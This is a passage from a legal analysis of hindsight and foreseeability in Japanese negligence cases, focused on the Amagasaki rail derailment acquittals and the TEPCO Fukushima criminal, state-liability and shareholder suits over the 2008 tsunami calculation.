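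Funayama's article is not entirely consistent about hindsight. It warns against projecting the regret many Japanese people felt after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami onto earlier decisions. But it also criticises the judges for ignoring society's efforts to become safer since then, although those efforts could not show what Yamazaki should have done in the 1990s.

In *補足説明資料* (2009), a submission to a review of the official accident report, Shigemi Omori, who had spoken at briefings for the bereaved families, made a similar case for a duty to look for danger. According to *事故の再発防止に資する事故調査システムのあり方*, the review team's account of accident investigation in Japan, the team had to examine whether JR West's approaches to members of the investigating commission had influenced the official report.

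According to Omori's quotations, the accident report accepted that JR West's head of safety promotion knew a speeding train could derail on a curve. But only two such derailments had occurred since the company was founded in 1987, neither with casualties, and the report concluded that JR West might not have found it easy to see that the problem was urgent. Omori replied that the same report listed five derailments since 1974, and that, incidental details aside, all five were cases of speeding on a curve.

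Whether earlier accidents look like warnings depends on how one describes them. The Hokkaido derailment can be described as "speeding on a curve," which also fits Amagasaki, or as "a freight train running away downhill," which does not. The broader description seems natural after Amagasaki, but engineers in 1997 had a real reason to use the narrower one, because a long slope can make a train speed up without the driver doing anything.

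Omori's point about near misses is harder to dismiss. The Kobe court noted that JR West had 65 reports of incidents caused by drivers dozing and 333 caused by inattention between 1989 and 2008, and that none gave a curve as the location. Omori argued that drivers had not reported speeding on curves because the company punished them for mistakes. JR West later acknowledged part of this in *朝向未來實現鐵路安全之路*, the Chinese version of a statement from nearly 16 years after the accident. It calls the derailment an organisational accident and asks why the company did not install ATS on the curve earlier and why it managed train crews in a way that people saw as punitive. If drivers were afraid to report mistakes, the lack of reports about curves is poor evidence that the curve seemed safe.

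If courts judge executives only on what they knew, executives become easier to acquit the less their company investigates its risks. Maeda finds this objection to the 2017 decision fairly persuasive, and suggests that a nuclear plant operator could be criminally negligent if it never simulated accidents caused by earthquakes or tsunamis. But Maeda still regards the acquittals as correct under current law, which requires the danger to have been foreseeable enough by the standards of an ordinary transport operator. On this view, executives can be guilty of failing to investigate a risk only if an ordinary person in their position would have seen a reason to investigate it.

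Onuki also saw no reason to think that the presidents had knowingly put off protecting the curve or avoided finding out about the danger, because the company was already installing ATS along the line. This reasoning does not settle how a court should treat executives who receive a specific warning and postpone action. Kitagawa (2014), in *Railway Accidents and the power of prosecution*, wrote that the Kobe acquittals had impressed on Japanese society "the limits to pursuing the criminal liability of company officers". Those limits were harder to defend in the TEPCO case because, although the defence could cite the 2017 decision, the company had commissioned a tsunami calculation for its own plant. Maeda considers the final TEPCO ruling a continuation of the courts' established approach to negligence.

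## The TEPCO criminal judgments: excluding "bias from hindsight"

Unlike JR West's presidents, who could say that nobody had warned them about the curve at Amagasaki, two of the three TEPCO defendants knew of a calculation that gave a tsunami of up to 15.7 m at Fukushima Daiichi. The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 m above the local reference sea level, so a wave of that height could flood them, cut off the power and stop the cooling. The criminal case depended on how seriously the defendants should have taken this calculation before 11 March 2011.

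The designated lawyers asked for five years in prison for each defendant, VOA reported. All three courts that heard the case worked from much the same record of warnings, which the Tokyo High Court (2023) set out in detail.

### What the executives learned, and when

Two groups of experts published conflicting views of the danger in 2002. In February, a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers released a method for calculating the highest tsunami that a nuclear plant should withstand. Engineers model earthquakes similar to past ones in the same areas, varying details such as the angle of the fault to find the highest resulting wave. The committee did not include a source near the Japan Trench off Fukushima, where it had no reliable record of a tsunami from the previous 400 years. Its method gave a maximum of 5.7 m at Fukushima Daiichi.

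In July, a government earthquake body published the Long-Term Assessment. Its experts grouped together the tsunami earthquakes of 1611, 1677 and 1896. Tsunami earthquakes raise large tsunamis without shaking the ground strongly. The experts treated a strip along the trench, about 800 km long and 70 km wide, as a single region, and concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could happen anywhere in it. Three earthquakes in 400 years averages one every 133 years, or about a 20% chance of another in the next 30 years. This was the chance for the whole strip, although *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* describes it as the chance of an earthquake near Fukushima. For any particular 200 km stretch, the experts estimated one such earthquake every 530 years, which implies about a 5.5% chance in 30 years.

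In August 2002, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, then Japan's nuclear regulator, asked TEPCO whether its plants were safe. TEPCO's engineers had asked one of the earthquake experts what the new view was based on, and he or she replied only that opinions had differed but the group had settled on "anywhere". The engineers told the regulator that the plant was safe by the civil engineers' method, and that they would take the new view into account in a study of probabilities. The following March, the earthquake body graded the reliability of its own conclusions from A to D, giving an A to the expected size of the earthquakes but a C, meaning "somewhat low", to both their location and probability.

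New safety guidelines in September 2006 required plants to withstand any tsunami that could reasonably be expected during their working life, even a very rare one. The regulator told operators to recheck their existing plants and report the results. TEPCO's engineers thought they might fail this review unless they used the Long-Term Assessment, so in January 2008 they asked an affiliated company to model the 1896 earthquake as if it had struck off Fukushima. The company reported in March that the water could reach 15.707 m at the southern end of the site, and in April that it would rise to 19.933 m against a vertical wall around the main buildings.

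Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, heard about the 2008 calculation on 10 June. The engineers told him that the Long-Term Assessment was unreliable and gave no clear grounds for placing the earthquake off Fukushima. But they said that experts involved in the safety review wanted TEPCO to use it, so the company would have to. Muto asked them for more detail about the hazard and possible defences.

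When they met again on 31 July, the engineers said that an offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen, take at least four years, and lower the water by only one or two metres at the seawater pumps, which stood on ground 4 m above the reference level. Muto decided that TEPCO should ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, use the existing method for the safety review in the meantime, and build whatever defences the study showed were needed. TEPCO's staff then obtained the agreement of outside experts. In December one of these experts, a senior member of the government's earthquake committee, told the staff that they would need positive evidence to justify not preparing for the earthquake, and suggested looking for traces of old tsunamis along the Fukushima coast.

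Takekuro, then head of the nuclear division, learned from Muto in August 2008 that the calculation had given a high figure, and heard the figure itself in April or May 2009. Staff also told Takekuro about the doubts and said the study would take several years. Katsumata knew less. At a meeting on 11 February 2009 that all three defendants attended, a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 m was possible. The courts found no evidence that anyone explained the basis for this estimate to Katsumata.

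The two sides disagreed about whether TEPCO had already accepted the Long-Term Assessment before Muto's briefing. Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for the victims, argues in *福島原発事故刑事裁判の被害者意見陳述を終えて* (2019) that the company's leaders had approved its use in February and March 2008, and that the June meeting was meant to decide on tsunami defences. If he is right, Muto's July decision was a retreat from an agreed plan, which would look much worse than a request for more research.

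A TEPCO manager had told prosecutors that executives approved raising the assumed tsunami height at a meeting on 16 February 2008, where a handout proposed "7.7 m or more". The Tokyo High Court was unconvinced. Notes of the meeting did not mention tsunamis, the affiliate had only just begun its calculation, and in May a TEPCO engineer told other power companies that TEPCO had not yet decided. The handout gives the manager's account some support, but the engineer's message from May 2008 is better evidence of what TEPCO had decided by then than the manager's recollection after the accident.

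### How likely a tsunami above 10 m seemed

TEPCO also had estimates of the annual exceedance probability, the chance that a tsunami exceeds a given height in a given year. Experts disagreed about whether a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima, so the analysts calculated the hazard under each view, gave each view a weight, and combined the results. They set the weights using surveys of experts by the civil engineers' committee.

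| When TEPCO had the estimate | Reactor | Yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 m | Weight given to an earthquake like that of 1896 off Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | 1–4 | just under 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| June 2008 | 6 | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 60% |
| 28 March 2011 | 4 | just under 1 in 10,000 | 25%, plus 35% for one like that of 1677 |

In the 2004 survey, the five seismologists gave an average weight of 62% to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. The average among all respondents, including engineers, was 41%. Eleven experts answered a similar question in 2009. On average, they gave 33% to an earthquake like that of 1896 happening anywhere, 32% to earthquakes happening anywhere but with less fault movement in the south, and 35% to earthquakes happening only where they had happened before.

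The Tokyo High Court refused to conclude from these averages that seismologists widely accepted the Long-Term Assessment. Individual answers varied widely, respondents seemed to have understood the question differently, and the surveys did not follow the careful procedure that American specialists recommend for collecting expert opinion. These are good reasons not to rely on the exact percentages, but the surveys still show that specialists took the possibility seriously before the accident, and a risk can be foreseeable even if most experts do not accept it.

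The court also compared the 2004 estimate with safety targets that an expert panel of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had proposed in 2006. These allowed damage to a reactor core about once in 10,000 years and failure of its containment about once in 100,000 years. The judges noted that the estimate was slightly below both figures and took this as a further sign that the defendants had no duty to stop the plant.

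This comparison is weak. The judges thought that the method behind the 2004 estimate had many shortcomings, so the estimate was a poor basis for reassurance. The targets also cover accidents from every cause, and a tsunami risk just under 1 in 100,000 would have taken up nearly the whole allowance for containment failure, leaving little for earthquakes, fires or equipment faults. The engineers had also shown Muto a higher estimate in June 2008, which the court did not consider when it made the comparison. That estimate was for reactor 6, whose main buildings stood on higher ground, but if the yearly chance of water above 10 m was similar at reactors 1 to 4, that chance exceeded the containment target.

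The 2004 estimate is also hard to reconcile with the Long-Term Assessment. If there was a 50% chance that an earthquake like that of 1896 happened off Fukushima every 530 years, the average yearly chance was about 1 in 1,060. For the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 m at the plant to be below 1 in 100,000, about 99% of these earthquakes would have to fail to produce one there. This is possible, because the 15.7 m in the 2008 calculation was the highest result from many variations. The analysts may also have assumed a different earthquake frequency, but the judges did not examine the discrepancy.

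The estimate of just under 1 in 10,000 reached TEPCO 17 days after the earthquake. Provisional figures may have reached its engineers from late 2010, but the court found no reliable evidence of this, and nothing suggested that the executives had seen them. The higher estimate may help to show how dangerous the site was, but not what the defendants knew.

### Enough foreseeability to shut down a plant

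In 2019, the Tokyo District Court first had to decide what the defendants should have done. The designated lawyers listed tsunami defences such as sea walls and watertight doors, and argued that TEPCO should have stopped the reactors until these were ready. But they did not claim that TEPCO could have finished them before the earthquake. The judges concluded that only a shutdown by early March 2011 could have prevented the accident, so they asked whether the tsunami was foreseeable enough to oblige the defendants to order one.

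Because stopping the plant would have affected the electricity supply, and TEPCO would have had to justify it to local governments and other bodies, the judges required evidence reliable and specific enough to make a tsunami above 10 m reasonably predictable given what was known at the time. They accepted that the defendants could have foreseen such a tsunami to some extent, but held that the Long-Term Assessment did not meet this standard. Its experts had not explained why differences in the seabed between the north and south of the strip did not matter. Neither the government's disaster council nor the nuclear regulator had adopted its conclusions, and no other power company had stopped a reactor because of it.

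The Tokyo High Court agreed and made the standard a "realistic possibility" that a tsunami would rise above the 10 m ground. It thought the Long-Term Assessment carried too much weight for a nuclear operator to ignore, and that TEPCO should have examined it carefully. But in the judges' view, the experts had no positive evidence for an earthquake off Fukushima and had included the area only because they could not rule one out. The judges also objected to putting an uncertain earthquake into the civil engineers' method, which was designed for areas with a known history. They reasoned that varying the details of an earthquake that might never happen there added one kind of uncertainty to another.

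The judges were less careful with the reliability grades. They thought the two Cs together would give an impression of quite low overall reliability. The designated lawyers replied that the C for location meant only that nobody knew where in the strip the next earthquake would strike. The earthquake body's definition partly supports the lawyers, because the body still expected an earthquake somewhere in the strip, but the definition also mentioned the shortage of data. Treating the two Cs as separate reasons for doubt counted the same weakness twice, because both came largely from the same few past earthquakes.

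*Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*, by Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, is the main English-language critique of the District Court's acquittals. It argues that the judges changed the question by treating a shutdown as the only precaution, when TEPCO could have moved its emergency power supplies to higher ground or put them in watertight bunkers. It also argues that the judges demanded less care from people running a nuclear plant than courts routinely demand from drivers.

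The complaint about the shutdown is partly unfair to the judges, because the designated lawyers chose not to argue that TEPCO could have finished other defences in time. The paper rightly argues that cheaper precautions should require less foreseeability, but the prosecution also had to prove that those precautions would have worked. The paper also cites the many large tsunamis on the Sanriku coast, further north, to show that the only uncertainty was when the next one would come. However, experts disagreed about whether an earthquake capable of causing such a tsunami could happen near Fukushima Daiichi.

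Writing after the High Court's judgment, Maeda defended the acquittals but described the case as close to the limit of what prosecutors could bring. The designated lawyers had said that judges should decide how reliable the Long-Term Assessment was on purely scientific grounds. Maeda replied that scientists can estimate the chance of an earthquake but cannot determine how large that chance must be before the law requires a shutdown, because that depends on the harm, the value of the activity and what the public expects.

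Some scholars think this kind of weighing has no place in cases about nuclear plants. Maeda's commentary on the final ruling cites a textbook by the legal scholar Yasuda containing the view that criminal law permits no risk at all in running a nuclear plant. The courts did not accept this and weighed the danger against the burden of a shutdown.

Maeda also supports the High Court on the burden of proof. The designated lawyers had argued that an official assessment should count as reliable unless there was a special reason to doubt it, and the judges replied that this would make the defendants prove their innocence. The judges were right about criminal trials, but a careful operator could have presumed the assessment reliable when deciding on precautions before the accident. The expert who told TEPCO's staff in December 2008 that they needed evidence to justify not preparing was giving safety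 advice. That advice is evidence of what at least one expert thought prudent at the time, and the judges could have given it more weight without changing the burden of proof.

### Five arguments that the High Court rejected as hindsight

The Tokyo High Court referred to hindsight much more directly than the courts in the railway cases did. This does not prove that its judges avoided the bias, since warnings about it have little effect. As Rachlinski pointed out, referring to hindsight also creates the opposite danger, that judges may use it as an excuse to dismiss a good argument.

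On page 44 of the judgment, the court considered the claim that four defences together would have prevented the accident: a sea wall, barriers at the openings of the buildings, watertight doors for rooms with vital equipment, and backup cooling equipment on high ground. A witness had said that this was not physically impossible, and a simulation suggested that a sea wall in the best position would have kept out much of the water. The judges replied that the argument depended on information gained only after the earthquake.

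This was fair for the sea wall, because an engineer has to know which tsunami is coming to choose the best position. It was less convincing for watertight doors. In 2006 the regulator had asked operators to consider tsunamis higher than their plants were designed for, and in April 2007 TEPCO said it would look into making electric motors watertight. Then an earthquake in July 2007 shut down its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and TEPCO moved staff to earthquake protection. So the idea of keeping water out of vital equipment did not come from hindsight, though the lawyers still had to show that the doors would have been strong enough.

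The designated lawyers also complained that the District Court had considered only a shutdown and not the other defences. On page 51, the High Court answered that their argument about those defences was plainly based on hindsight, so the lower court had been entitled not to take it up. The High Court added, more convincingly, that the lawyers had said before the trial that they would not argue that completing the defences would have prevented the accident. A court can hold lawyers to the case they chose to present. But if an argument is properly before the court, the court should examine it before rejecting it as hindsight.

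On page 57, the judges considered the claim that later events had proved the Long-Term Assessment right. When the earthquake body revised the assessment in 2019, it kept its view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and the 2011 earthquake had partly matched that view. The judges held that a partial match with later events did not show that the assessment had solid grounds beforehand.

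The court's point about hindsight is strongest here. A forecast can turn out correct even if the forecasters had little evidence for it, and an executive can judge it only by that evidence. The forecast also matched the 2011 earthquake only in part. The experts had expected a magnitude of about 8.2, but the earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and ruptured six regions at once, a possibility they had not considered.

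However, the judges themselves used the 2019 revision. It stated that scientists still did not understand well how tsunami earthquakes happen, and the court took this as a sign of how limited the 2002 assessment had been. It is reasonable to infer that scientists understood them no better in 2002. But this uncertainty did not favour TEPCO, because it was equally a reason to doubt that the sea off Fukushima was safe.

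The defence pointed out that the regulator and other power companies had not fully adopted the Long-Term Assessment. The designated lawyers replied that the regulator had uncritically followed TEPCO and that the other organisations had made the same mistake. The court rejected this reply as reasoning backwards from the result (p. 59).

This was the least fair of the five. People could have asked in 2010 whether the regulator had formed its own opinion or relied on TEPCO's, because the question concerns events before the accident. The answer affects how much weight the regulator's silence deserves as evidence. The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) recorded that TEPCO did not give the regulator the 2008 calculation until 7 March 2011, so the regulator could not have objected earlier to how the company was handling it. The judges had better evidence in the plans of the government's disaster council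 and of the prefectures of Fukushima and Ibaraki. These bodies had considered which earthquakes to prepare for and left out the one in the Long-Term Assessment.

The Tokyo High Court uses the phrase "bias from hindsight" on page 66, in its answer to a claim that the executives should have gathered more information. The affiliate had also modelled what would happen if an earthquake like that of 1677 struck off Fukushima, and in August 2008 it reported a tsunami of up to 13.552 m. According to the designated lawyers, the civil engineers' committee had more or less agreed by 7 December 2010 to use this earthquake. The lawyers argued that if the executives had kept up with the committee's work, they would have learned that a tsunami above 10 m was credible. The judges replied that, once they excluded bias from hindsight, nobody had shown specifically how gathering this information would have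 prevented the accident.

The result was reasonable, because Muto had already commissioned the study, and the committee had still not settled how to model such an earthquake when it met on 2 March 2011. But the lawyers were not using hindsight when they relied on the state of the committee's work in December 2010, because it predated the accident. Their difficulty was showing what the executives would have done in the remaining three months, when only a shutdown could have helped.

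### Why the real tsunami counted on one question and not another

The Tokyo High Court refused to let the lawyers use later knowledge, but relied heavily on such knowledge itself to find that the proposed defences might have failed. These positions are consistent because foreseeability and causation are different questions. Information from after the accident cannot show what a person could have foreseen, but a court needs it to decide whether a precaution would have prevented the harm that occurred. For example, to decide whether an inspection would have saved the café's customer, a court needs to know where the fault in the toaster was, even if nobody knew this before it exploded.

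To judge fairly, the court should therefore first ask which precaution a careful person would have taken with the information available at the time, and then whether that precaution would have worked against the actual event. If the court chose the precaution using knowledge of the event, it would be expecting the defendant to have known what would happen.

The High Court mostly followed this order. In the 2008 calculation, the water reached the site mainly from the south. Engineers who relied on it would have built walls there, reaching 17.5 to 22 m above the reference level, but none in front of reactors 1 to 4. The actual tsunami came from the east, directly at the front of the buildings, and may have risen above 17 m in places. A later reconstruction showed that TEPCO would have needed a wall in front of the reactors, and that part of the southern wall would have had to reach about 24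 m instead of 17.5 m.

The judges applied the same test to watertight doors. Without any sea walls, the tsunami in the 2008 calculation would have flooded the main parts of the turbine buildings to a depth of about 1 m. The real tsunami would have flooded them to about 4 or 5 m or more, even with walls designed for the smaller one. Water four or five times as deep exerts four or five times the pressure at floor level, not counting the force of the wave and the debris it carries. The judges concluded that the prosecution had not proved doors designed for the expected flood would have held.

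The weak part of the court's reasoning is its assumption that careful engineers would have designed the defences closely around one simulation, which the court had just described as highly uncertain. Engineers who took that uncertainty seriously might also have protected the front, or made the doors much stronger than the calculation required. The prosecution had to prove this and did not, so the court could still find the evidence insufficient. But that finding does not show that no sensible defence would have worked.

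The judges relied on hindsight at one point in their reasoning. The designated lawyers had argued that TEPCO should have shut down the reactors until it finished the tsunami defences. The judges replied that the defences would not have prevented the accident, so this amounted to requiring a shutdown during work that turned out to be useless. But nobody could have known in 2008 that the work would be useless, so the 2011 tsunami could not show whether TEPCO had a duty to shut down the reactors.

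The reply also does not settle causation, because the shutdown could have prevented the accident by itself. Suppose a café owner should have unplugged a dangerous toaster until an electrician repaired it. Even if the repair would have failed, the customer would have been safe while the toaster was unplugged. The acquittals did not depend on this argument, since the judges had already found that the tsunami was not foreseeable enough to require a shutdown.

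The District Court had used later knowledge more appropriately when assessing how difficult a shutdown would have been. According to the designated lawyers, stopping the reactors would not quite have been enough, and TEPCO would also have had to keep the reactor vessels full of water to be certain of avoiding the accident. The judges thought that this idea came from knowledge gained after the earthquake and that carrying it out would have been technically very difficult at the time. A court can use later knowledge to determine what would have prevented an accident, but it cannot assume that the defendants would have thought of it.

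### The final ruling and Justice Kusano's opinion

The Supreme Court of Japan reviewed only whether the High Court's conclusions were unreasonable in light of logic and experience, and on 5 March 2025 it unanimously held that they were not. The judges relied on the lack of positive support for the Long-Term Assessment, its low reliability grades, and evidence that safety agencies and local governments had not fully adopted it. They did not discuss hindsight. Because the court did not weigh the evidence again, its ruling adds authority to the acquittals but little independent evidence that the tsunami was hard to foresee.

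Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the result but added an opinion about what the executives should have done. He admitted that this might seem superfluous, but considered it part of a justice's job after a disaster on this scale. He accepted that the executives could not have ordered a shutdown on their own judgment unless the tsunami was probable enough for them to justify the decision to TEPCO's stakeholders. But he argued that they had a separate, more urgent duty to report the 2008 calculation to the government promptly.

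Kusano based this duty on the law governing power plants. Under the Electricity Business Act as it then stood, the minister of economy, trade and industry could order an operator to repair, modify or temporarily stop using a plant that did not meet technical standards. The law therefore provided a way to make a plant safer even if its owner did not want to act, but only if the government had the relevant information.

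The opinion gives three reasons why TEPCO had to report the calculation. The Long-Term Assessment came from the official body for earthquake research, so TEPCO could not ignore it even though some experts disagreed. The regulator had instructed TEPCO to recheck the plant and report the results. And a tsunami of 15.707 m could have had a severe effect on the site. TEPCO received the calculation around April 2008 and reported it on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. Kusano concluded that the company had failed in its duty for more than two years and ten months.

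Kusano then considered whether a prompt report could have prevented the deaths and injuries. Each reactor had to stop for an official inspection at least once every 13 months, and could pass only if it met the technical standards. If the government had quickly ordered defences against the tsunami in the 2008 calculation, every reactor on the 10 m ground would have stopped within 13 months of the order. None could have restarted until the defences were ready, and TEPCO could not have finished them before March 2011. Kusano thought that the reactors would therefore have been idle when the tsunami came, and that the harm might not have happened even if they had lost all power.

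On this timetable, all the reactors would have stopped before the earthquake even if the government had taken about 21 months to issue the order after a report at the end of April 2008. But Kusano acknowledged that a court would have to examine carefully whether the government would have issued such an order, and whether it should have.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would have. An official who reviewed TEPCO's safety recheck did not think the company needed to use the Long-Term Assessment. When the earthquake body revised the assessment in March 2009, the regulator classed the new edition as "reference information", the category that did not require a plant to be reassessed. A figure of 15.7 m for a particular site might have worried the regulator more than a general statement about the trench, but a criminal court would need proof of this.

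The delay of two years and ten months was also the company's, not each defendant's. The evidence shows that Muto learned the figure in June 2008 and Takekuro in April or May 2009, but nobody showed that Katsumata ever knew of the calculation. A defence lawyer could also argue that the regulator had asked for the results of a completed review, not for every calculation along the way. The prosecution would therefore have had to prove when each executive became personally responsible for reporting.

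Still, Kusano's duty fits the evidence better than a duty to shut down the plant. Reporting a calculation takes very little effort, so it should require much less foreseeability. The executives did not have to decide whether the Long-Term Assessment was correct, because the report would have let the government decide. The argument also does not depend on hindsight to identify the warning, since the calculation was alarming enough in 2008 for engineers to take it to Muto and for Muto to commission further research.

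The High Court thought it was a mistake for the calculation to combine the Long-Term Assessment with the civil engineers' method, but Kusano wrote that the calculation applied the method correctly. They may have been addressing different questions, since a result can be too uncertain to justify closing a plant and still be important enough to report.

The designated lawyers had not charged the executives with failing to report the calculation, and Kusano accepted that the lower courts did not have to tell the lawyers to change the charge. The criminal case was over, so no court would decide whether the failure to report was a crime. Maeda emphasised that Kusano had supported the acquittals, and saw no way to predict whether Kusano's opinion would influence the civil cases. In one civil case, the Tokyo District Court (2022) had ordered four former directors to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen,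 but the Tokyo High Court later cancelled the award.

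## The same tsunami evidence before other decision-makers

The criminal judges were among several decision-makers who judged, after the accident, how seriously TEPCO should have taken its warnings. A citizens' panel did so before them, when it ordered the indictment in July 2015. On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court held, by three to one, that the state did not owe residents damages for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. Less than four weeks later, in a suit that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former directors to pay 13.321 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that order on 6 June 2025.

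These decision-makers all had the Long-Term Assessment and the 2008 calculation, and all knew about the accident. But they had to answer different legal questions, and they considered different precautions.

| Decision | Question | Standard | Precaution | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' panel, 2015 | Should the executives stand trial? | Votes of at least 8 of 11 members | Shutdown while TEPCO prepared defences | Yes, the danger was foreseeable |
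| Tokyo High Court, criminal case, 2023 | Were they guilty of negligence? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Shutdown | No, it was not foreseeable enough |
| Supreme Court majority, 2022 | Would a government order have prevented the accident? | Residents had to establish that it would | Seawall | No |
| Justice Miura's dissent, 2022 | The same, and was the government's inaction unlawful? | High probability of prevention | Seawall and watertight buildings | Yes to both |
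| Tokyo District Court, 2022 | Did directors breach their duty to TEPCO and cause its losses? | High probability of prevention | Watertight buildings | Yes, for four of the five |
| Tokyo High Court, shareholders' suit, 2025 | The same | Civil standard, applied to foreseeability alone | Shutdown | No |

The District Court required a high probability that the precaution would have worked, not just the better-than-even odds that usually suffice in American civil trials. That standard is closer to the criminal one, and the difference in standards of proof probably explains less of the disagreement than the choice of precaution does.

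### The citizens' panel and the "one in ten thousand"

In January 2015 prosecutors had refused for a second time to charge the executives. They argued that a judgment of negligence must exclude what people learned from the accident, and that safety engineers cannot prepare for everything and have to set a limit. The panel agreed that negligence required the executives to have been able to foresee the danger in concrete terms, but it set a much lower threshold for meeting that requirement.

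The panel accepted that experts disagreed about the Long-Term Assessment and that its data were limited. But an official body had published it on a scientific basis, and the panel recalled the criticism that a failure to use such knowledge had worsened the damage from the 1995 Kobe earthquake. It also cited earlier floods at nuclear plants, including a seawater leak at Fukushima Daiichi in 1991 that submerged an emergency generator. In 2006 a study group that TEPCO's engineers attended had found that a tsunami 1 m above ground level at reactor 5 could cut off all power if the water kept coming. The panel concluded that anyone at TEPCO who knew of the assessment and the calculation could have foreseen a disaster, however reliable the assessment was.

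The panel took its test partly from a 1992 ruling on the Ikata nuclear plant, in which the Supreme Court said the purpose of reactor licensing was to ensure that a disaster would not happen *man ga ichi ni mo*. This common idiom means "even by the remotest chance", or literally one chance in ten thousand. The panel did not use it as a number, and never said how improbable a tsunami would have to be, or how weak the evidence for it, before an executive could ignore the risk. It therefore did not really answer the prosecutors' point about drawing a line.

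The panel and the prosecutors also disagreed about whom to compare the executives with. Prosecutors asked what an ordinary person in the same position would have predicted, and thought that nobody had expected a tsunami so far above the 10 m ground. The panel replied that the ordinary person here was someone responsible for nuclear safety who put safety before cost, as such people should. The panel's standard doesn't necessarily reflect hindsight, since a court can hold an industry to a higher standard than the industry set for itself. But it makes what engineers actually believed in 2008 much less relevant, and evidence of those beliefs is some of the best protection a court has against hindsight.

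One of the panel's inferences looks vulnerable to hindsight. The panel thought that Katsumata, the chairman, must have heard of the 15.7 m figure by June 2009, because defences would have cost at least tens of billions of yen and it was unthinkable that staff would not tell him. The criminal courts found no evidence that anyone had told him. In 2009 the figure was disputed, and there were many other problems to deal with, including the recovery of another plant from an earthquake. It is after the accident that the figure seems too important for anyone to have left out of a briefing.

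Near the end of its reasons, the panel wrote that people must remember how terrible the damage was and that, in view of this result, the executives' attitude called for a proper legal judgment. This is closer to outcome bias than to hindsight bias, because the panel used the damage to assess the executives' conduct and not the probability of a tsunami. Its reasons on foreseeability come earlier and rely on documents from before 2011, so the passage does not show that the panel would have decided differently without knowing the outcome.

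### A seawall facing the wrong way

The residents who sued the state argued that the economy minister should have used the Electricity Business Act to order TEPCO to protect the plant. The Supreme Court majority assumed that the minister had issued such an order, based on the Long-Term Assessment, and asked what would have happened next. It did not decide whether the minister could have foreseen the tsunami or had acted unlawfully.

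Before the accident, Japanese plants relied mainly on keeping the site dry. The majority therefore thought that TEPCO would have built a seawall designed for the tsunami calculated in 2008, mainly on the south-eastern side. It reasoned, much as the High Court later did in the criminal case, that such a wall, even with some margin, would probably have let in a lot of water from the east. The actual flood was about 5.5 m deep around the main buildings, while the calculation gave 2.6 m at most. The majority therefore concluded that the residents had not established that an order would have prevented the accident.

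The actual size of the tsunami thus helped the state. Knowing how an accident happened may help a judge imagine a precaution that would have stopped it, but may also help the judge see why the one people would actually have chosen would not have worked.

Justice Kanno, who joined the majority, addressed arguments that relied on later knowledge. Nuclear operators now make buildings watertight in case water gets past a wall, but Kanno regarded this as a lesson of the accident and saw no sign that experts had seriously discussed it earlier. He compared the case to a railway accident that a safety device would have prevented, at a time when neither the law nor normal practice required the device. He also admitted that, in hindsight, both TEPCO and the state had been far too slow to examine the Long-Term Assessment.

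Justice Miura's dissent is the strongest reply to this argument. Miura held that the rules already required protection against extremely rare tsunamis, that uncertainty was a reason for more caution, and that the minister could have recognised the danger by about July 2003, a year after the Long-Term Assessment appeared. The 2008 calculation gave a tsunami height more than five times the 3.122 m that engineers had assumed when the plant was licensed. After an error that large, Miura argued, nobody could reasonably trust a single new figure and a wall built to match it. In Miura's view, TEPCO also needed watertight buildings, both while it built the wall and afterwards, and could have recognised this before the accident.

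Miura also responded to the lack of expert discussion by pointing out that TEPCO had not published the calculation, so outside experts could hardly have debated what to do about it. In his view, the majority had relied on the habits of an industry that had not examined the danger properly to predict what a lawful response would have been.

The calculation supports Miura on where to put the wall. According to briefing papers that the Tokyo High Court described in 2025, it gave a tsunami height of 9.3 m on the eastern side of reactors 1 to 4, where the ground was at 10 m. The margin was only 70 cm, and everyone agreed that the model was uncertain. An engineer could have seen that the margin was narrow without knowing where the water would come from in 2011. It is harder to say whether a slightly higher eastern wall would have stopped enough of the real tsunami, and Miura's conclusion relied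 on watertight buildings to keep out the water that came over it.

Justice Kusano agreed with the majority but considered a different hypothetical, in which the minister did nothing and the smaller earthquake in the Long-Term Assessment struck instead of the real one. If that earthquake would also have caused a nuclear accident, he thought there might be a case for making the state pay for the damage it would have caused. But he concluded that the plant would probably have survived. The smaller earthquake would not have shaken the ground hard enough to cut off outside power, reactor 3 was drawing electricity through reactor 2 that day because of maintenance, and reactor 4 was not running.

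Kusano wrote that it was chilling how much of this depended on chance. Maintenance schedules in March 2011 may help to decide causation, but they could not have reassured anybody in 2008, because nobody knew then which reactors would be running when a tsunami came. Kusano accepted that this dependence on chance could be a good reason to find that the state had a duty to act.

### The shareholders' suit in the District Court

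The shareholders sued five former directors, including the three criminal defendants, and any damages would go to TEPCO. The Tokyo District Court first considered how reliable a forecast must be before directors have to act on it, a question the citizens' panel had left open. Preparing for every published prediction would use up money needed for real dangers, and extra equipment can create risks of its own. But scientists cannot run experiments on large earthquakes and have few past ones to study. If directors could wait for complete data or for all the experts to agree, they would leave plants exposed to tsunamis that could happen.

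The court looked at how experts had produced the forecast. Unless a forecast was clearly unreasonable as science, directors had to act on it if a public body had gathered a substantial number of qualified experts who had examined the question seriously and reached a common view. A single researcher's paper would not be enough. The Long-Term Assessment met the standard. Leading researchers had discussed it at three levels of the earthquake body, and nobody in those meetings had said that a tsunami earthquake could not happen off Fukushima.

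TEPCO and the directors argued for a stricter rule, under which directors had to prepare only for tsunamis that had happened before or that scientists agreed could happen, and only if experts could say where they would start and how often they would occur. The judges replied that this rule would let a company do nothing about a serious danger just because its details were uncertain. Doing nothing was especially dangerous with tsunamis because a plant is safe while the water stays below its ground level but may lose all its power once the water rises slightly above it, which engineers call a cliff edge.

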